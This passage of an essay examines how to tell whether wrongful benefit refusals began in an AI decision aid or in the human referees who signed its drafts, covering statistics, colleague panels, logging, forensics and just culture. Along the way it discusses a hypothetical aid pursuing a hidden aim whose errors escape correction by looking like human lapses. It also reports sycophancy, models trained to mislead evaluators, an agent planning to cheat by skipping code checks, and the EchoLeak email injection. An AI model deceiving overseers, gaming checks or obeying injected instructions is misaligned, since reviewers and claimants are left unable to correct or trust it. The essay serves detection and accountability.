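| A misaligned aim | The tool pursues an aim of its own that refusals serve | Retraining or replacing the model |

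The files would look the same whatever the cause, because they describe only what the referee did. But each cause needs a different correction, and the wrong one could make things worse. If the cause were a misaligned aim, repairing the code that reads attachments might remove one symptom and leave the aim in place.

A person can also instruct an aid to favour one outcome. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how Grok, xAI's chatbot, brought up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its standing instructions in May 2025. The aim of the change, whatever it was, came from the person who made it.

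Even a bias that seems self-serving may have an ordinary explanation. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models scored CVs they had written above equally good ones written by people or by other models. The measured bias against human-written CVs ranged from 67 to 82 per cent. Similarly, every model tested in *BiasLab* (2026) favoured the use of AI in hiring. The first bias would disadvantage applicants who wrote their own CVs, and the second would slant the advice a model gave an employer about whether to buy AI software. Neither result shows that a model was trying to help itself. Models may simply give higher scores to text that resembles their own output, and they may have learned a favourable view of AI from what people write about it.

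### Approvals as training data

An organisation that wants to improve its decision aid can readily use the drafts that approvers have signed as examples, but a signature shows only that someone accepted the draft, not that the draft was right.

A hypothetical tool drafts 1,500 appeal decisions and gets 150 wrong, which is the 10 per cent that Nevada's contract would allow. Its errors favour neither outcome, with 75 wrongful refusals and 75 wrongful payments. The wrongful refusals mostly come from omitted documents, which are harder to notice than the misquoted rules behind the wrongful payments. Referees therefore catch 80 per cent of the wrongful payments but only 40 per cent of the wrongful refusals, and they sign the remaining 15 wrongful payments and 45 wrongful refusals.

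If the developers then train the next version on the signed drafts, those 60 errors count as correct answers, and three-quarters of them are refusals. The overrides would also supply 60 corrections of wrongful payments but only 30 of wrongful refusals. The next version would probably make fewer wrongful payments, while its wrongful refusals would fall more slowly or even rise. A tool that began with no lean would then favour refusal because its approvers missed more wrongful refusals than wrongful payments.

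Using approvals to test the aid causes a related problem. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in excerpts from recorded conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The majority's labels matched 40 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions when annotators worked unaided, and 81 to 87 per cent when they could see the suggestions. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels, the same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the aided ones.

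The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination choices in the unaided labels, with four instances, but it had 19 when people labelled with GPT-4's suggestions in view. Identifying the themes took judgment and the annotators were not experts, so referees applying a statute might be harder to sway. But Nevada's contract relies on state workers to judge whether the tool's rulings are correct. If they read a ruling before forming their own view, the tool's measured accuracy will probably be too high.

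Developers of language models have known about the underlying problem for years. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) pointed out that a model trained this way can exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate as good. It cited research in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured the effect in a programming test. The training raised human approval by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness, and evaluators became more likely to accept wrong answers.

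### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-documented case involved the public rather than professional approvers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. The errors were directional because they favoured whatever the user already thought.

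OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had not intended to make the model flatter users, but its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, had together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

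OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. They included no specific test for sycophancy, and the general tests looked good. A small group of users also tried the model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to train the model, so flattery would have improved the result. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

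The episode supports one part of step 5, because it shows that a system can learn a bias from people's approval without anyone intending it. It also counts against step 4, because OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the old version on the Monday. But flattery in a public chatbot is easy to see, and OpenAI was watching how people used the new version in its first days. Users also had no reason to blame themselves for the flattery. A tool that wrongly refused a few more benefit claims each week would be much harder to notice, and referees would have signed the wrong decisions.

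### What a misaligned aid would need

A misaligned aid could benefit from the blame placed on approvers only if its errors served its aim. Random errors would hurt that aim about as often as they helped it. Each error would also have to be one that a tired or hurried person might have let through. Such a person might overlook a missing certificate on page 40, but if the aid refused every claimant from one town, the refusals would not look like oversights for long. The aid would also benefit only while nobody compared its errors, because a comparison would show what they had in common.

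Organisations correct the faults they notice in an aid and keep the ones they record as staff errors. After several versions, many of the errors left in the aid would look like human lapses, even if all of them had started as bugs. This would not require the aid to know about blame or plan for it. The same process would preserve errors that served a misaligned aim.

Such an aid would also have to make many errors to change many outcomes, and the more it made, the easier the bias would be to detect. This limits its effect only if the organisation counts the errors.

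### Objections to step 5

Nobody appears to have established a case in which a deployed decision aid pursued a hidden aim and escaped correction because approvers took the blame. The experiments with persuasive chatbots show that people can be led, but not that aids in use are trying to lead them, because the researchers wrote the hidden aim into the chatbots' instructions. A defender of step 5 might reply that if the argument is right, evidence would be missing because the files would hide it. But the same reply could be made about an aid with no hidden aim, so it doesn't support the argument.

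Developers can also find faults without incident files by testing an aid before release, running the same case with different wording, or measuring its preferences on the topics an employer cares about, which is what *BiasLab* proposes. Warnings may also help. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw notices identifying its manipulative tactics shifted their beliefs towards that aim 78 per cent less than those who did not. However, the notices worked partly by highlighting manipulative language, which a draft that merely left out a document might not contain.

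Bugs, bad targets and learned habits are all common, and any of them is a more likely explanation for a run of wrongful refusals than a hidden aim. In most offices, I think they are much more likely.

 The objections bear on intent, though, and an inquiry can test the direction of the errors before it settles why they lean.

### Testing 45 errors out of 60

Suppose an inquiry finds 60 wrong decisions that referees signed, and 45 of them are refusals. If refusals and payments were equally likely, the chance of 45 or more refusals would be the number of ways to get 45, 46 and so on up to 60, divided by all the possible sequences:

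P = [C(60,45) + C(60,46) + … + C(60,60)] / 2^60 = 0.000067

Here C(60,k) is the number of ways to choose k errors from 60. The result is about 1 in 14,900. If the inquiry had not decided beforehand which direction to look for, it should double this to about 1 in 7,400.

The number of errors matters as much as the proportion. If six of eight errors are refusals, the proportion is also three-quarters, but chance would produce at least that many refusals 14 per cent of the time. For 15 in 20 the figure is 2 per cent, and for 30 in 40 it is 0.1 per cent. A single team might never collect enough errors to distinguish a bias from chance.

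An even split is often the wrong comparison. Salvi and colleagues could compare their readers' choices with a baseline of 20 per cent because they had picked the sponsored books at random, but a benefits office has no baseline set in advance. Most claimants may deserve to win, in which case mistakes made at the same rate on good and bad claims would mostly be refusals. Referees may also have leaned towards refusal before the tool arrived. If 70 per cent of their unaided errors were refusals, 45 or more refusals in 60 errors would occur by chance 24 per cent of the time, and the inquiry would have no evidence that the tool had changed anything.

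The inquiry should therefore compare the 60 errors with those that referees make on similar appeals without a draft. That baseline is uncertain. If the unaided cases contained 20 errors, split evenly, Fisher's exact test, which allows for the small size of both groups, gives a probability of about 1 in 27. This is far weaker evidence than 1 in 14,900, although both calculations use the same 45 refusals.

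Both sets of errors must also be found in the same way. People who wrongly lose benefits complain, but people who wrongly receive them rarely do, so complaints would mostly concern refusals even if the tool favoured neither outcome. Independent reviewers could avoid this problem by deciding a random sample of aided and unaided cases again.

Errors in the signed decisions may favour one outcome even when errors in the drafts do not. In the earlier example, the tool made 75 errors in each direction, and the referees' uneven checking left 45 in one direction and 15 in the other. The inquiry would therefore have to count the drafts that referees rejected as well as those they signed.

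Even if the errors in the drafts favoured one outcome, that would be little evidence about intent. Chance is unlikely to produce 45 refusals in 60 errors, but a bug that drops scanned attachments could do so as easily as a misaligned aim could. If the inquiry thought a bug was 100 times more likely than a misaligned aim before seeing this result, and both would produce it equally often, it should still think so afterwards.

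Before anyone knows the cause, the office can stop using drafts for the affected appeals, reopen the refusals and pay the people it wrongly turned down. Further tests can then narrow it down. If the lean disappears when staff type out the scanned documents, the fault is probably in the software that reads them. If it appeared only after the developers began training on signed drafts, the approvals are the first thing to check. An inquiry that ruled out such causes would have more reason to consider whether the model has a misaligned aim, but would need the model's own records to investigate that.

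## Did the error begin in the machine?

Most organisations investigate incidents one at a time, and an investigator can't tell from a single wrongful refusal whether errors lean in one direction. The investigator can still ask whether this error began in the machine. The most direct test is to have other approvers decide the same case in the same amount of time, some with the recommendation and some without it.

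### The substitution test

This comparison extends an older test for deciding whether someone deserves blame. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, credits it to Neil Johnston. After an accident, the investigator imagines replacing the person involved with someone in the same line of work with similar qualifications and experience. If the substitute would probably have behaved the same way, given how events looked at the time, blame serves only to "obscure systemic deficiencies" and to fault one of the victims. Reason also suggests asking real colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same kind of mistake.

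The test comes late in Reason's sequence of questions, after an investigator has asked whether the person meant to cause harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke clear and workable rules. Failing the test does not prove negligence. A just-culture guide from Vietnam Airlines tells investigators to look for causes such as insufficient training before considering negligence. It also asks whether the person has committed unsafe acts before. With a decision aid, a bad record may only mean that the approver gets more of the cases the aid handles badly.

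In Reason's test, the investigator imagines whether a substitute would have made the same error. An investigator who already knows that a medical certificate was on page 40 will find it hard to imagine missing it, while colleagues who like the accused may be quick to say they would have missed it too. The test also cannot distinguish a misleading draft from a misleading file, because a substitute would fail in both cases. Giving the case to real people, with and without the draft, deals with both problems.

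### Forty referees and one appeal

Suppose a referee spends 15 minutes on an AI-drafted refusal and signs it, and a later review finds that the draft left out a medical certificate. The investigator gives the file and the draft to 20 referees of similar experience, and only the file to 20 others. Everyone has 15 minutes. The refusal is approved by 17 of the referees with the draft, while 4 of those without it refuse the claim.

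The error therefore came mainly from the aid. If the draft had made no difference, the chance of a gap at least this large would be about 1 in 23,000 (one-sided Fisher's exact test).

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the chance that the referee who signed would have decided correctly without the draft. If everyone who would have erred alone also errs with the draft, the draft caused 13 of the 17 errors, or 76 per cent. But the draft may have saved some people from a mistake, perhaps by pointing them to the right rule. It saved at most three, because only three people decided correctly with it. If it saved all three, only one of the 17 would have erred anyway, and the draft's share rises to 94 per cent. If the referee was typical of the panel, the chance is therefore between 76 and 94 per cent, before allowing for the small sample.

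If only 3 of 20 had approved the draft, the approver would have been mainly at fault, because most colleagues caught the mistake. The agency should still correct the aid. If 17 refused with the draft and 16 refused without it, the most likely cause would be the file or the rule, since nearly everyone made the mistake either way.

Giving both groups the same time separates the effect of the draft from that of the workload, but 15 minutes may be enough to check a decision and too little to write one. The investigator should therefore record unfinished cases as undecided. A third group could have the draft and an hour. If 17 of 20 people with the draft approve the refusal in 15 minutes but only 2 of 20 do so in an hour, the draft introduced the error and the time limit kept most people from catching it.

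### Small panels and wary colleagues

Few offices can spare 40 referees, and smaller panels give weaker evidence. With ten in each group, a result of 8 against 2 would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time. With five in each group, 4 against 1 would occur by chance about 10 per cent of the time, although the proportions are the same. Even with the panel of 40, the estimate is imprecise. The gap was 65 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 35 to 80.

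The choice of colleagues can also decide the answer. In the breast cancer experiment, wrong AI estimates misled junior radiologists far more than senior ones, so a panel of seniors would blame a junior whom a panel of juniors would clear. It is fairer to compare approvers with people of similar experience, but the difference between the two panels would still help whoever assigns the work. Colleagues from one office may also share a bad habit, such as never opening attachments, so a panel from another office is a useful check.

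People who know they are being tested tend to check more carefully, especially if they guess that the case went wrong. This makes the aid look less misleading and the approver more careless than they really were. If 17 of 20 colleagues sign even when alert, that is strong evidence in the approver's favor, while only 3 of 20 signing is weaker evidence against them. If the office already plants wrong drafts in its approvers' queues, the investigator can reduce the problem by planting this case too.

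The panel in the example takes ten hours of referees' time. An office with 145 incidents a month would need about 1,450 hours to test them all, so it would have to reserve panels for serious incidents or for one typical case from a suspicious cluster.

### First judgement, advice, final decision

Panels show what approvers in general would do. To learn what happened to a particular approver, the investigator needs to know what the approver thought before seeing the advice, what the advice was, and what the approver decided. For a yes-or-no decision, these three facts have eight possible combinations.

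| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | What the combination shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement, with no sign of how much the approver relied on the aid |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The error came from the approver or from a later step, such as entering the decision |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The approver caught the aid's error, which makes this a near miss |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The approver gave up a correct view after seeing wrong advice |
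| Wrong | Right | Right | The aid probably corrected the approver |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The approver kept to a mistake despite correct advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both erred, and the advice may have confirmed the approver's mistake |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The approver reconsidered and rejected both answers |

The fourth combination is the clearest evidence that the error began in the machine, but it does not excuse every approver. If 17 of 20 colleagues also followed the draft, almost anyone would have been misled, but if only 3 did, this approver accepted it too easily.

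If the approver's first judgement and the aid's advice were both wrong, the approver would probably have erred without the aid. An investigator would then look for a common cause, such as a mislabelled document. But the aid may still have contributed, because the approver might have checked again if the advice had differed from their own judgement.

Most files contain only the advice and the final decision, so when both are wrong, they don't show whether the approver abandoned a correct view or never had one. Asking the approver afterwards is unreliable, because someone facing discipline has a reason to say they had doubts, and even an honest person may struggle to recall what they thought before reading persuasive advice. The software therefore has to store the approver's first judgement before it displays the advice. If both appear on one screen, busy approvers will read the advice first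 and enter a judgement to match.

This takes time. In the earlier example of 100,000 recommendations a month, one extra minute per case would take about 1,670 hours, or the work of ten full-time staff. Many appeals would need more than a minute, and a referee who had to form a considered view of a complicated one would redo most of the work the tool was meant to save.

Recording a first judgement in a random 5 per cent of cases would cut the time needed to about 83 hours, but would cover only about seven of the month's 145 incidents. The sample would be enough to estimate how often approvers abandon correct judgements, but not to explain most individual incidents. An organisation could add to the sample the cases where a mistake would do the most damage, and let approvers answer "unsure" so that nobody has to invent an opinion. Recording a judgement may also change what approvers do next,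 since some will defend an answer they have committed to, even against good advice.

### What the file should contain

An investigator cannot run a fair panel or fill in the table unless the organisation has kept the details of the original decision.

| Record | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether other incidents involved the same version, and whether an update came just before them |
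| Inputs | Whether the missing certificate ever reached the model |
| Recommendation as displayed | What the approver could see without opening another page |
| Options not shown | Whether the aid had considered granting the claim and left that option out |
| Stated confidence | Whether the screen gave the approver a reason to doubt the draft or a false assurance |
| Viewing time | How long the approver had the draft and each document open |
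| Edits | Which parts of the draft the approver had checked closely enough to change |
| Override reasons | Whether colleagues had already objected to similar drafts |
| Later outcome | Whether the decision, or an override, turned out to be right |

What the reviewer saw on screen should be recorded separately because it may differ from what the model wrote. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed. She describes a reviewer who reads a short summary of software changes, and the record may not show whether that person saw the riskiest decisions. If a referee's screen cut off the list of documents after ten entries, a saved copy of the full draft would make the referee look more careless than they were.

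Viewing time is easy to misinterpret because a document can be open without anyone reading it. The investigator should compare viewing time with the approver's workload that day and with the time colleagues spent on similar drafts.

### Three kinds of cause

If the comparison suggests that the error began in the aid, someone still has to find out what went wrong inside it. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents involving agents into three kinds and identify the records that would reveal each kind. A tool that retrieves documents and drafts decisions is similar enough to an agent for the scheme to be useful.

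System factors come from how developers built the aid. They include its training data, the developers' standing instructions to the model, and the code that passes information in and out. To find them, investigators need development documents, logs of changes between versions, and logs of that code.

Contextual factors, such as an unclear request, an illegible document or a database that the aid could not reach, come from the particular task and its setting. The relevant records are the user's request, any outside information the model received, and details of the tools it used, including their versions and errors.

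Cognitive errors are failures in handling information. The aid may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a poor action or carry out the chosen action incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to classify faults in behaviour and do not assume that the system thinks as people do. A record of the model's output and any written reasoning helps in investigating all three kinds of cause.

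The records can help locate the fault in the case of the missing medical certificate. If the certificate is absent from the logged inputs, the fault arose before the model ran. The software may have dropped the attachment, which is a system factor, or the database may have been unavailable, which is a contextual one. If the certificate is in the inputs but the draft does not mention it, the model made an error of observation. If the draft mentions it but treats it as irrelevant, the model made an error of understanding. If the model's output discusses it properly but the referee's screen does not show that discussion, the fault is in the code that prepares the display.

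Cognitive errors are the closest to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues hold that they arise from system and contextual factors. An investigation that ended with "model overlooked document" would therefore be no better than one that ended with "referee did not review all documents", because the investigator would still not know why the model or the referee missed the document.

Their example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, shows the limits of public information. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but outsiders cannot tell whether the model misidentified the hidden instructions as a user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues would need the assistant's logs, its reasoning and the details of the fix to judge whether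 Microsoft had fixed the right problem.

### Replays, reasoning and expired logs

Running the same case again may not show whether a suspect aid made the error, because language models can give different answers to the same question. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists things that may have changed since the incident, including the model version, its settings and the documents it retrieves. The supplier may also have updated the model without telling anyone.

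A replay that does not reproduce the error is therefore weak evidence that the aid was not at fault. If the aid omits the certificate in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 replays will all include it. With 60 replays, that chance falls to about 5 per cent, provided that the investigator has the same version and inputs. If the supplier has changed the model, replays cannot show what the old one did, however many are run.

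A model's written reasoning can help an investigator, but it may not explain the model's answer. Many models produce a reasoning trace, a text of intermediate steps, before they answer. Ezell and colleagues describe a test of one of OpenAI's agents in which the trace revealed a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. But they also cite research showing that a trace may not reflect how a model actually reached its answer, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. If a trace states that the model considered every document, the investigator should check this against the inputs and try the case without the certificate. If the draft never changes, the certificate probably played no part in it.

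Logs may also expire before anyone complains. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. These terms protect privacy, which matters when the inputs include medical certificates, but a claimant who finds a lawyer six weeks after a refusal would be too late for a 30-day log. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an investigation begins, and storing logs for longer in settings where incidents are more likely or more serious. An agency that keeps its own copy does not have to rely on how long its supplier keeps logs.

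### Benavides v. Tesla

A supplier may not hand over data it still has. On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the crash killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. In the resulting lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the court had to decide how much responsibility the driver and the company each bore.

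The car had sent Tesla a record of the crash. Electrek (2025), whose account draws on the trial transcript and is hostile to Tesla, reports that within about three minutes the car uploaded its video and sensor data to the company's server and deleted its own copy. The police and the plaintiffs sought this record for years. The plaintiffs hired Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, to recover data from the car's Autopilot computer, and those data revealed the upload.

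An order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) records Tesla's explanation that it indexed each crash record first by the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer and then by a trip number, so staff could search by either. An outsider would not have known which numbers to ask for, or that the record existed.

The Spokesman-Review reports that Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for related costs. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable, with damages of $243 million. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Tesla has asked an appeals court to overturn it, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash.

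A failure to find a record delays an inquiry equally whether it is honest or dishonest. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that in a separate Florida case, the judge ruled in October 2025 that Tesla had acted wilfully, or with deliberate disregard, towards two 2023 court orders to hand over test documents. Tesla had produced 123,000 pages on 25 July 2025, four days before the hearing on whether to punish it.

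The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had a wrecked car to examine and could pay an expert. A claimant who wrongly loses unemployment benefits has no such evidence and cannot pay an expert, and the agency that refused the claim may not hold the records itself. An agency can make sure it has them by requiring the supplier, in its contract, to deliver the log of each decision when the aid makes its recommendation. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could also apply pressure by encouraging or requiring structured forensic reports before they settle major claims.

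### What investigators can establish with different access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify AI investigations by how much of the system the investigator can access. White-box access includes the trained model, the process that produced it and its training data. Grey-box access covers records of the system's use, such as logs, instructions and retrieved documents. Black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs.

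They illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate the same events.

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that supplied the model | White-box | Tampered training examples probably caused the steering | High |
| The financial firm | Grey-box | A suspect entry in the document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the firm's policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
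| The regulator | Black-box | The behaviour was systematic, but the cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

A supplier may have updated its model by the time a regulator asks about it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the version, settings and documents that produced it. Without this link, an outsider cannot be sure of having examined the model that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their whole procedure as a first draft that nobody has yet tried on a range of real cases.

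Much of the evidence closest to an incident disappears first. The exact text given to the model, for example, may be lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. The training data lasts for years but stays with the developer. The organisation that uses the aid must therefore collect the short-lived evidence itself. The European Union's AI Act should help, because it requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

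The supplier has the best evidence about where the error began, but also the strongest interest in the answer. In the invented case, the supplier's high-confidence finding implicates its own training data. A real supplier might look less hard, or report only what its contract requires. An outside expert with temporary white-box access could check the supplier's work.

White-box access matters most when an inquiry suspects a misaligned aim, because investigators who have the model can compare it with an earlier version or study its internal activity. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat such techniques as indicators because results on large models are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Even with full access, an inquiry may be able to show that a lean came from training but not what aim, if any, lay behind it.

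### Automated failure attribution

Reading logs takes experts time, so researchers have asked whether AI can do it. Most of their work concerns systems in which several AI agents share a task and pass results to one another. When the final answer is wrong, an automated method tries to identify from the transcript which agent and which step caused the error.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes Who&When, a benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, and concludes that even leading models are poor at finding the step. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the benchmark contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with its decisive error. In the original tests, the best scores were 53.5 per cent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the decisive step. An organisation that used such a method to record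 the cause of a failure would send its engineers to the wrong step about six times in seven.

The faulty step is harder to find than the faulty agent, partly because one agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can therefore choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. If the fault in a decision aid were one failed search among 30 steps, naming "the drafting model" would be correct but would not identify the search.

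Newer methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a method that traces how an error spreads from step to step, and reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares. Step accuracy was still markedly lower than agent accuracy for all of them. A simpler approach in the same paper, in which a language model screens the transcripts directly, found the right agent in 53 per cent of runs from a hand-built system and the right step in 19 per cent. For runs from automatically generated systems, the figures were 42 and 29 per cent.

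Another approach is to write down in advance what a correct run should look like. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, in which a language model generates rules that a correct run should satisfy. AgentRx checks every step against these rules and passes the list of violations to a second stage for judgement. An appeals office could write some of these rules by hand. A rule that the draft must mention every document in the file would catch the missing certificate before the referee saw the draft, without anyone diagnosing a failure.

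The benchmark runs involve only AI agents, so the scores do not show how well these methods would separate a machine's error from an approver's. Which step they blame would also depend on how the researchers define the failing step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* defines it as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. If a draft omits a certificate and a referee signs the draft, the failing step is the draft.

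*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, places the error at the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure. With a human approver, that step is the signature, because until then the referee could still have refused. Every wrong draft that passed through an approver would therefore count as the approver's failure, however persuasive the draft was. This result depends on what "feasible" means. If 17 of 20 competent referees sign the same draft in the time allowed, refusing it was possible, since three did, but an investigator who recorded the signature as the cause would be describing something almost any referee would have done.

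## Incident reporting and punishment

Logs and panels of colleagues can't fully replace the approver's own account. A referee may know that the tool tends to drop faxed attachments, or that everyone in the office stopped opening attachments months ago. But a referee who has signed a wrong decision has good reason to keep quiet about it, especially if nobody else has noticed.

Let d be the chance that someone else discovers an approver's error, P the penalty if they do, and p the penalty for reporting it first. An approver who cared only about the penalty would report the error if p were less than dP. Few claimants who wrongly lose benefits ever prove it, so d is small. If d were 5 per cent, the approver would report only if p were less than a twentieth of P. An agency can encourage reporting by lowering p, raising d through audits, or making it an offence not to report.

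### Separate investigations

The purpose of a safety investigation is to find causes and prevent recurrence, not to assign guilt or punishment. Annex 13 to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, makes prevention the sole objective of accident investigations. The agency also tells countries to keep proceedings about blame or liability separate.

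One reason to separate safety investigations from disciplinary or criminal ones is that witnesses talk more freely to someone who can't punish them. The inquiries also need different answers, because a disciplinary panel is finished once it decides whether the referee fell below the expected standard, but a safety investigator still has to find out why the draft left out the certificate. The investigator can recommend a change because a fault is probable, while a criminal court needs much stronger proof to convict.

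American aviation separates investigation from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the FAA can fine airlines and suspend pilots' licences. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the Board's report as evidence, but they can use factual reports by its staff. A jury may therefore hear how fast the aircraft was flying but not what the Board thought caused the crash.

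An agency that used a decision aid could divide its evidence in a similar way. Both inquiries would have the log of what the referee saw and signed, but only the safety investigator would have the referee's confidential statement.

### Just culture

Complete immunity would protect a referee who took bribes. James Reason proposed a "just culture", in which people feel safe to report mistakes but know which conduct their organisation will punish. The EU's aviation Regulation 376/2014 protects staff whose actions fit their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

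David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring the idea into American hospitals, distinguishes human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour, each of which calls for a different response.

| Conduct | What it means | A referee's example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | An unintended slip or lapse | Approves the wrong file after a misclick | Support the person and redesign the screen |
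| Risk-taking | A choice whose danger the person doesn't see or believes is justified | Stops opening attachments because the drafts are nearly always right | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a serious, unjustified risk | Knows that the tool drops medical certificates, and signs refusals unread to leave early | Discipline |

Automation bias often belongs in the middle row. People who check less after hundreds of correct drafts are responding to experience, even if the response is unwise. After a serious harm, an investigator can easily mistake this for recklessness because the danger then seems obvious. The category should depend on what the referee knew at the time. Two referees who skipped the same check were equally careless even if only one claimant lost their home.

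The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that someone has to decide which category applies, and much depends on who that is. A manager who chose the tool and set the workload would have an interest in calling a referee reckless. A panel that included other referees would judge more fairly, particularly if it knew how many colleagues had signed the same draft in a substitution test.

### Whether protection brings in more reports

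Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more detected errors. Detected error rates ranged from roughly 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days. An interviewer who did not know these rates found that staff discussed mistakes openly in some units and feared the consequences in others, and the more open units tended to have higher detected rates.

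Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to reveal mistakes, rather than making more of them. Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, and nobody knew the true number of errors. But the study shows why a manager should be careful with incident counts. An office that makes 100 errors and reports 10 will appear three times as safe as one that makes 60 and reports 30.

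Denmark saw a larger change in reporting over time. In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why controllers did not report their mistakes. Parliament passed a law in 2001 that protected people from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage and negligence due to alcohol or drugs. It also made breaches of confidentiality punishable. Peter Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, recorded 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

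Reports increased about 65-fold, but the law had also made reporting compulsory, so the figures cannot separate the effect of protection from that of the new duty. Many of the additional reports may have concerned minor events. Some evidence from the Netherlands suggests that prosecution reduces reporting. Prosecutors there charged controllers over a 1998 near-collision at Schiphol airport, and Bert Ruitenberg, a Dutch controller, wrote that incident reports fell by about half afterwards.

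The United States has run a confidential reporting scheme for much longer. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding about their permitted altitude. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

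The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. NASA staff remove details that could identify the reporter before publishing a report. A pilot who files within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent violation may not qualify.

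The long life of NASA's reporting system suggests that pilots trust it, but its reports can't show how often a problem occurs because reporting is voluntary. Once NASA has removed a reporter's identity, it also can't ask them further questions. A similar system for decision aids could remove the approver's name but keep the model version and type of case, which analysts need to pool reports.

### Accountability and careful checking

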